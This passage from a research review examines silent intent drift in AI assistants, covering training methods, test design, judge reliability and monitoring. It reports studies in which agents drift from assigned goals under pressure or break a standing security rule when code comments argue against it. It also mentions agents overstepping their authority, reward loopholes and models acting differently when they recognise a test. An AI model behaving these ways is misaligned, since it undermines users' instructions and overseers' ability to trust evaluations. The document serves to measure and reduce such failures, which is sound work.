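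One explanation for intent drift is that models get little practice at following changes. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make chat models helpful, mostly rewards single replies. If a grant writer asks for a work plan, a judge may prefer a polished plan to a question about who will do the fieldwork, even if the user then needs half of the plan rewritten. Tack and colleagues cautiously conjecture that training teaches models to use the context they are given, but a user who changes their mind needs them to disregard part of it.

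The most direct evidence is a comparison in the CollabLLM study. Wu and colleagues trained a model to help edit documents, and found that rewarding replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation led to better documents and less text for the user to read than rewarding only the immediate reply. However, the simulated users kept the same goal throughout, so the study didn't test whether the model could follow a change in intent.

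Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on their maths conversations with changing requests, rewarding only a correct final answer. In fewer than 50 training steps, its accuracy rose from 64% to 76% on such conversations and from 94% to 95% on complete requests. Practice on one kind of test usually raises scores on that test, whatever made them low, so the quick gain fits a lack of practice but doesn't prove that was the cause.

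Ordinary training seems to teach models to follow plainly worded updates when they can see the whole history. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) found that leading models answered every question about such updates correctly under those conditions. If lack of practice is the problem, it must be with harder cases, such as changes that users phrase indirectly or that the model has to carry forward in its own notes.

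### Scoring the whole conversation

CollabLLM's method estimates how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation:

1. The model writes a possible reply.
2. A user simulator with a goal of its own continues the conversation with the model for a few turns. This happens several times, because the conversation could go in different directions.
3. A program scores each continuation.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply.

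The score for a conversation is

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity score.

The task score measures the final result, the middle term penalizes long conversations (λ sets how heavily), and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

Suppose the assistant writes the whole work plan at once and the simulated users then have to correct it. If the three terms average 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, the reward is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.2. If the assistant first asks who will do the fieldwork, the terms might average 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. Training would therefore favor asking before writing the plan.

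Wu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B this way. One solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when told to ask questions. On coding problems, the figures were 13.0% and 11.0%. The instruction alone also made the model ask unnecessary questions.

CollabLLM's task score compares the result with one fixed answer, so the method doesn't teach a model to follow changes in what the user wants. It could if the program scored each conversation against what the user wanted at the end.

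### Weakening the pull of earlier answers

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models' tendency to stick to their own earlier reasoning. They took conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a problem the model usually solved when it was given in a single message, and used GPT-4o to identify what had gone wrong. GPT-4o attributed 70 to 90% of the failures to the model's earlier replies.

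Their remedy uses the model's own answer to a complete request as a guide. In one of their settings, the user starts with a full request that contains wrong values and then corrects them one by one. The final reply earns a reward for being correct and another for being something the original model would plausibly have written if it had received the corrected request in one message. If that model gives the reply's n tokens the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the second reward is

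(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216 and the reward is its cube root, 0.6. A reply that still plans around 2,000 euros should score lower, because the model would rarely write it after a request that mentions only 3,000.

This reward may miss a single old value in a long document. If one wrong token in a 500-token budget has a probability of 0.001, where the right token's would be near 1, the reward falls by only about 1.4%, so the reward for correctness has to catch the error. Chen and colleagues report that their method beat standard fine-tuning and that training on maths also helped with code.

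### Training models to write better notes

Supersede trains a model to keep its notes up to date. The model reads one session at a time and rewrites a short set of notes after each. It never sees the old sessions again and must answer a final question from the notes alone. In one example, the user says they have settled in Chicago, talks about other things, and later mentions moving to Atlanta. The model earns a reward of 1 if its answer to "Which city do I currently live in?" includes Atlanta.

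Patel's tests suggest that stronger models still need this skill. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of questions about updated facts when it had the full conversations, but 77% when it had only notes of at most 300 characters.

Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 artificial episodes, and the average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. The method learns from differences between good and bad attempts, so training stopped when nearly every attempt succeeded. On 78 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark, which the model hadn't seen in training, correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This result comes from a single training run, and Patel acknowledges that it doesn't establish statistical significance.

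The reward also has a loophole, because the program only checks that the current value appears. An answer that names both Chicago and Atlanta gets full marks. Supersede includes an optional penalty for old values, which Patel didn't use in this run. But the penalty applies whenever an old value appears, so it could also lower the score of a helpful answer such as "3,000 euros, up from 2,000".

Mehri and colleagues also trained models to write better notes, using their MultiSessionCollab benchmark. After a session, the model writes several versions of its notes. A judge compares each version with the messages in which the user had to insist on a preference, and rewards notes that cover all of those preferences without inventing any. The last column of the table shows the results for the two models they trained.

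| Model | Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Correct drafts (%) | 36.21 | 35.18 | 39.64 |
| | Corrections per session | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct drafts (%) | 34.04 | 35.51 | 36.75 |
| | Corrections per session | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.85 |

Training helped both models, but the simulated users never change their preferences, so the reward favors complete notes over up-to-date ones. If a user insisted on short answers early in a session and long ones later, the judge's list would contain both messages.

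### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a model learns to imitate a teacher, usually a larger model. In the IntentFlux study, Zhang and colleagues used distillation to train StateForge's tracker, which lists the active requirements.

Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the small tracker writes its own updates and the large tracker corrects them. If the small tracker only copied the large one's lists, it would not be trained to recover from its own mistakes. For example, if it wrongly leaves the survey section in the list after session 5, it starts session 6 from a faulty list, and the large tracker's examples may never include a list like that.

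After one round of training, the score with a 2-billion-parameter tracker rose from 0.266 to 0.445. The same 122-billion-parameter model wrote the answers both times, so the gain came from the tracker. It is less clear that the small tracker now matches the large one, whose score of 0.428 the paper describes as comparable. The large tracker also scored 0.428 in a run where the untrained small tracker got 0.156, not 0.266, so the 0.445 and 0.428 may come from different setups.

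Zhang and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to do the tracking itself, using a teacher's written reasoning that spelled out each update to the requirements. The agent's score on conversations with changes rose from 0.296 to 0.461, or 0.444 when averaged over three attempts. Its score on complete requests in a single message fell from 0.745 to 0.718. The gap between the two conditions narrowed from 0.449 to 0.257, mostly because the agent did better on conversations with changes. The training tasks were separate from the 125 test tasks but came from the same benchmark, so part of what the agent learned may be how changes are phrased in IntentFlux.

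### Marking old values as out of date

*IACM-RL* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a written record with reinforcement learning. Before each action, the model writes a block of text with the current goal, the confirmed values, its last action and any open questions. When the user moves an alarm from 07:00 to 06:30, the model keeps 07:00 in the block but marks it as stale.

Training rewards the model for correct tool calls and for successfully switching to a new task. It subtracts 0.5 when the model goes back to a value that has been replaced and 0.8 when the model invents one. The model is also trained to act the same way without the block as with it, so that it learns to do the tracking itself.

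The method raised the average score over nine measures from 61.2 to 64.0 for an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on conversations with changes. Reinforcement learning without the block reached only 61.5, so more training alone added little. The table compares the two trained versions.

| Test | Without the block | IACM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| User changes a value, familiar tools | 75.6 | 76.1 |
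| User changes a value, new tools | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| No interruptions | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| Three messages of small talk | 34.1 | 50.7 |
| Three fake tasks and five messages of small talk | 25.6 | 36.8 |

The block helped most when the conversation contained distractions, and much less when the user changed a value. The scoring in the first two rows gives half credit for the right tool with a wrong value, so an agent that always used the old value could still score 50.

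The gain on new tools is also uncertain. On a measure that combines correct calls with a penalty for old values, the main run scored 36.3 with new tools, but two repeats scored 34.3 and 32.4, and the version without the block scored 32.4. With familiar tools, a variant that froze its block after the first turn outscored the full method on this measure (38.7 against 36.5). Only 258 of the 5,639 training conversations came from the main scenario in which the user changes a value, which may be why the model learned little about it.

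### Accepting changes without dropping other instructions

A model that learns to accept changes may learn to accept too many. Every training episode in Supersede contains an update, so a model can probably succeed in training by always using the last value mentioned. That strategy fails when the user refers back to an old value without meaning to restore it.

Chen and colleagues' method carries a similar risk. They found that models stick to their earlier replies about equally whether those replies are helpful or misleading. But they train only on conversations where the model did worse than it would have with a single message. The model therefore sees few conversation histories it should rely on during training, and might learn to discard good work as well as bad.

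Training a model to hold firm has the opposite risk, because a model that learns only to resist pushback could also resist a change in what the user wants. If a user says "surely two trips cost 1,500 euros" when they cost 1,800, the assistant should stand by its total. If the user says "make the limit 1,500", it should accept the new limit, because that is the user's decision.

The reward has to penalize a model both for missing a change and for losing requirements that still hold. Suppose a project has ten requirements and the user changes one. A model that misses the change still gets nine out of ten right, so a reward for each correct requirement barely penalizes it. A reward for the changed requirement alone wouldn't penalize damage to the other nine. Tack and colleagues' reward avoids both problems because the final answer is usually wrong if the model makes either error.

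Zhu and colleagues check for lost instructions in their test data, where every value the user didn't change must stay the same after a modification. Their looser training reward counts a call as correct if the tool and setting names match, even if some values are wrong.

None of these studies reports how often training made a model drop an instruction that still applied. Tack and colleagues' and Zhang and colleagues' scores on complete requests are reassuring about general ability, but each of those requests is a single message, so there are no earlier instructions to drop. The long IntentFlux conversations in which the user only confirms the original request would be a better check, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the trained agent's score on them.

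### From simulated users to real ones

CollabLLM provides the best evidence that training with simulated users can help real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the CollabLLM model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used conventionally trained models. The study measured how well the assistant collaborated overall and didn't separately test whether it adapted when users changed their minds.

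Mehri and colleagues compared assistants with and without memory in a study with 19 people, so the study doesn't show whether the training helped. Patel's test used conversations from an existing benchmark, so the people in them weren't responding to the trained model. Zhu and colleagues tested their model on tools it hadn't seen, but the conversations were simulated.

Simulated users may also make changes too easy to spot. A model could learn to react to the cue that opens most revisions in Tack and colleagues' conversations, but a grant writer might leave out the cue and just write "3,000 is fine". Tack and colleagues could test the trained model on revisions without the cue, since their software can also rephrase the user's messages in more natural language.

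## How to test for silent intent drift

Users don't complain about silent intent drift because nothing prompts them to check the work. To find out how common it is, a tester has to set up projects in which the user's wishes change in known ways, then check what the assistant produces.

### Rules for a fair test

- The tester must know the final intent. Otherwise, nobody can say whether the assistant departed from it.
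- Following an old requirement must change the verdict. The 1,940-euro draft meets both the old budget limit and the new one, so a test that checked only the total would pass an assistant still working to the old limit.
- The assistant must also get the same task cleanly, with the final requirements in one message. If it fails that version too, the changes may have nothing to do with the failure.
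- A control version must have the same length but no changes, because long conversations can lower scores by themselves.
- The final request must not restate the requirements, because that would give the assistant the answer.

IntentFlux follows all five rules, but Zhang and colleagues caution that when a task fails, someone has to inspect the output to tell whether an old requirement caused the failure, and which one.

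The assistant should also answer in its own words, since Guo and colleagues found that multiple-choice options can hide the use of old values. A tester with several questions should ask each one in a separate copy of the conversation, as Chao and colleagues did in the STALE tests, so that one question doesn't give away the answer to another.

### What to measure

Let N be the number of cases in which the user changed something, U the number in which the finished work follows an old requirement, and D the number of those in which the assistant discloses this. Then:

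- Old-requirement use = U / N
- Disclosed share = D / U
- Silent drift rate = (U − D) / N

A disclosure has to give the user something to check. "I've planned one field trip to stay under 2,000 euros" counts, but a table that lists one trip without the reason doesn't.

An assistant could bring its silent drift rate to zero by warning the user about everything, so the tester also needs cases where nothing changed. The false-alarm rate is the share of these cases in which the assistant reports a change or acts on one.

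The last measure is the session in which drift began, which is the first whose output follows the old requirement after the user changed it. If drift began in the same session as the change, the assistant probably missed the change. If it began later, the assistant registered the change and then lost it, perhaps during compaction.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) points out that a single drift score can't show what went wrong. The paper distinguishes between cases where the intention has disappeared from the context and cases where the agent attaches it to the wrong thing. An assistant that has lost the 3,000-euro limit needs a better record, but one that has applied "make it 3,000" to the word count needs a better way of matching changes to requirements.

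### How much a result can show

Suppose that in 200 cases the assistant follows an old requirement 30 times and discloses it six times. Old-requirement use is 15%, the disclosed share is 20%, and the silent drift rate is 24/200, or 12%. The 95% margin of error for a rate s is about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / N) = 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7.5% and 16.5%. If the assistant had never drifted silently in 200 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%.

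Even low rates matter in a long project. If the user makes 12 changes and the assistant has a 2% chance of silently losing each one, the chance that it loses at least one is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215,

or about 21%, if the losses are independent. At 1.5% per change, it would still be about 17%.

The losses may well be correlated. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran tasks four times each to see whether agents overstepped their authority. Among tasks where agents overstepped at least once, they did so in about 83 to 86% of runs. If silent losses cluster in the same way, fewer than 21% of projects would lose a change, but those that did would lose several.

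Clustering also makes repeated runs less informative. A tester might get 200 cases by running 50 projects four times each. If all four runs of a project always gave the same result, the margin of error would be 9 points instead of 4.5.

### Changes to follow and pressures to resist

A test needs both real changes of intent and distractions that leave the intent unchanged. Otherwise, an assistant could do well on a test with only real changes by always adopting the last value mentioned, or on a test with only distractions by never changing anything. Real changes and distractions can be hard to tell apart, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls telling acceptable adaptation from goal drift an open challenge. A tester who writes the user's messages can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance which of them change the intent.

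Early research on goal drift mainly tested the effect of pressure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, set a goal such as low emissions. The agent then received news articles and emails favoring another goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

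All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift considerably.

In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund met a target and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs with up to 64 such steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones. A grant assistant would make a similar mistake if it put the new 3,000-euro limit in the budget but left the single field trip in the work plan.

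Arike and colleagues also tried to find the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with filler of the same length led to much less drift, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

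Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models, because the best model already drifted so little. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the pressure test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) and found almost no drift in any of them over 30 steps, which supports that advice. But several drifted after taking over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already gone wrong. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the experiments. The same problem could arise in a project if the user switched to a newer model halfway through and it continued from a faulty draft.

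Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would follow a real change of goal. After 15 steps, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Both had passed the pressure test, so that test alone would have missed the problem. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

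A model's resistance to pressure can also depend on the requirement. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 consecutive requests, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and in all ten runs by the ninth request. The model showed no such drift when the rule favored security. A test should therefore include changes that fit the model's likely tendencies and changes that go against them, such as adding a safeguard in one project and dropping one in another.

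### Simulated users

Most of these tests need a simulated user, and simulated users are easier for an agent to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

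The simulators gave more details at once and pushed back less than people did. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Short messages leave more for the assistant to work out, so tests with simulators may underestimate silent drift.

The choice of simulator matters too. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with one simulator and 75.9% with another. Seshadri and colleagues then chose 18 tasks on which the agent's average success rate with a simulated user was 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator was therefore a much better stand-in for the first group than for the second.

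*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) reports that simulators can also lose track of their assigned goals. If the simulated grant writer went back to 2,000 euros by mistake, the grader would mark a correct budget as wrong. In an audit of 100 messages from the IntentFlux simulator, 96% carried out the planned change faithfully. Most of the others repeated a requirement unnecessarily, which could remind the assistant of something it had lost.

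Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For silent drift, testing with people can also show whether users notice the assistant's disclosures, which a simulator can't establish.

### Automated judges

A program can check whether a budget includes one field trip or two. Saebo and colleagues found that simple pattern checks detected broken rules more reliably than a language-model judge did. But deciding whether the assistant disclosed an old requirement usually requires reading what it wrote, so a large test will probably need a language-model judge.

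In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested the automated checks on their company's agent for ordering food and drink. In one set of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the check that decides whether a conversation passes flagged none of the 100.

But the judge had often flagged problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the contents of the order or its confirmation, but the judge had no category for such errors, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The final check didn't use the judge's scores. This is one company's product, but the lesson is easy to apply. A judge needs a category for old requirements, and the final check has to use its verdict.

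AI judges also have trouble following a requirement through a long history. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), they agreed well with people on questions such as which files an agent had read, but they struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions, because that required tracking its actions from start to finish.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), one judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2%. Agreement with people can also be misleading when failures are rare. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge of simulated users agreed with a human reviewer on 77 of 100 runs, but the reviewer had passed 90 of them, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed more often. Likewise, a judge that never reported silent drift would be right in 88% of the 200 cases above.

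A tester should instead report the judge's sensitivity (the share of real silent drift it flags) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone). People have to label some cases to measure these. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then use a standard correction:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

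Suppose the judge flags 12% of 200 cases. On 50 cases that people labelled as silent drift it flags 25, and on 50 other cases it correctly leaves 49 alone. Its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity 98%, so the corrected rate is

(0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.48 ≈ 21%.

The margin of error grows to about 13 points because both error rates are also estimates. If a judge never flags anything, the formula becomes 0/0, and the true rate could be anything.

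### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. This matters most for deliberate misconduct, which a model could avoid during a test. Silent intent drift is usually a mistake, and a model can't recover a requirement that its memory has lost just because it suspects a test. But it might reread the record more carefully or disclose more of its assumptions, in which case the test would underestimate the rate of silent drift.

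It isn't clear how large this effect is. Simulated users may reveal that a session is a test because they are more uniform and polite than people. One simulator in the study by Zhou and colleagues sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Testers can make a test less obvious by basing projects on real ones, with permission, and by placing changes in the middle of ordinary work. They can also compare the drift rate in the test with the rate in audited real projects, although a difference could have other causes.

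### A ten-session test

The test reuses the grant application's earlier figures: 900 euros per field trip, 1,040 for everything else, and room for 25 of the 40 pilot results on two pages. In session 1, the user also asks for as many trips as the budget allows. The old budget limit allows one trip and the new one allows two, so a program can check which limit the assistant used by counting the trips.

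| Session | What the user does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the four starting requirements and asks for an outline | The outline covers all four |
| 2 | Asks for a budget | One trip, 1,940 euros |
| 3 | Raises the limit to 3,000 euros | Two trips, 2,840 euros |
| 4 | Says "Remember when I thought we could do all this for 2,000?" and asks for an introduction | Still two trips |
| 5 | Drops the survey section | No survey |
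| 6 | Shares a colleague's application, which has a survey, as a model for the tone | Still no survey |
| 7 | Mentions that things have been hectic since the partner left | The assistant asks who will do the fieldwork, or marks it as unassigned |
| 8 | Asks for a timetable | Two trips, neither assigned to the partner |
| 9 | Sets a limit of two pages | The assistant says that the 40 results won't fit |
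| 10 | Asks for the final application | All current requirements, with any omissions disclosed |

Each session starts with an empty context and the memory feature being tested. After each session, the tester copies the project and asks for the complete application only in the copy, because the request might act as a reminder in the original. If the copies have two trips after sessions 3 to 7 but only one after session 8, drift began in session 8, when the assistant lost a change it had already made.

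In a second copy, the tester asks which requirements are active. The answer shows whether an assistant that still plans one trip knows the current limit.

The tester decides in advance how the user would settle the conflict in session 9, for example by keeping the two pages and dropping the 15 least important results. An assistant that asks gets this answer. One that drops 15 results without saying so has drifted silently, but the tester counts this separately because the assistant isn't following an old requirement.

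The same project also needs three other versions:

- In the clean version, the user gives all the final requirements in one message.
- In the gradual version, the user reveals them over ten sessions of similar length and never changes any. This separates the effect of changes from the effect of getting a request in pieces.
- In the false-alarm version, the user mentions someone else's 3,000-euro limit and says the partner is away for a week. The correct application still has one trip, a survey and the partner's fieldwork.

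To get 200 cases, the tester should write 200 projects that differ in subject, figures and order of changes, instead of running this one 200 times.

### Monitoring in real use

In real projects, nobody writes down the final intent in advance, so monitoring has to rely on substitutes for it. The easiest is to compare each output with the record of requirements. If a figure is 3,000 euros in the record but 2,000 in the budget, a program can flag the difference before the user sees the draft. This check misses any error in the record itself. If the assistant missed the partner's departure, the record and the work plan will both still include the partner, and the draft will pass.

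A sampled audit can catch some of these errors. With the user's permission, a reviewer reads the whole project, lists the requirements without looking at the assistant's record, and compares the list with both the record and the latest draft. If 2% of projects contain silent drift, a random sample of 149 projects has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If the reviewer recognises only half the cases, it takes about 300 audits to have the same chance of finding one. Auditors could sample more heavily from projects that have just gone through compaction or moved to a new model, where losses seem more likely, but they would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

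Automated judges can screen many more projects than people can, but a report of no problems means little unless people have checked a sample of the projects that passed. Users' corrections also provide evidence of drift, but only of drift the user noticed.

Reviewers can't see a decision the user made on the phone, or a wish the user never expressed. To find these, the software could occasionally show users a few entries from the record and ask whether they are still right. This uses up some of their patience, and users who have stopped reading carefully may confirm a wrong entry. A fall in corrections is also hard to interpret, because the assistant may have improved or users may have stopped checking.
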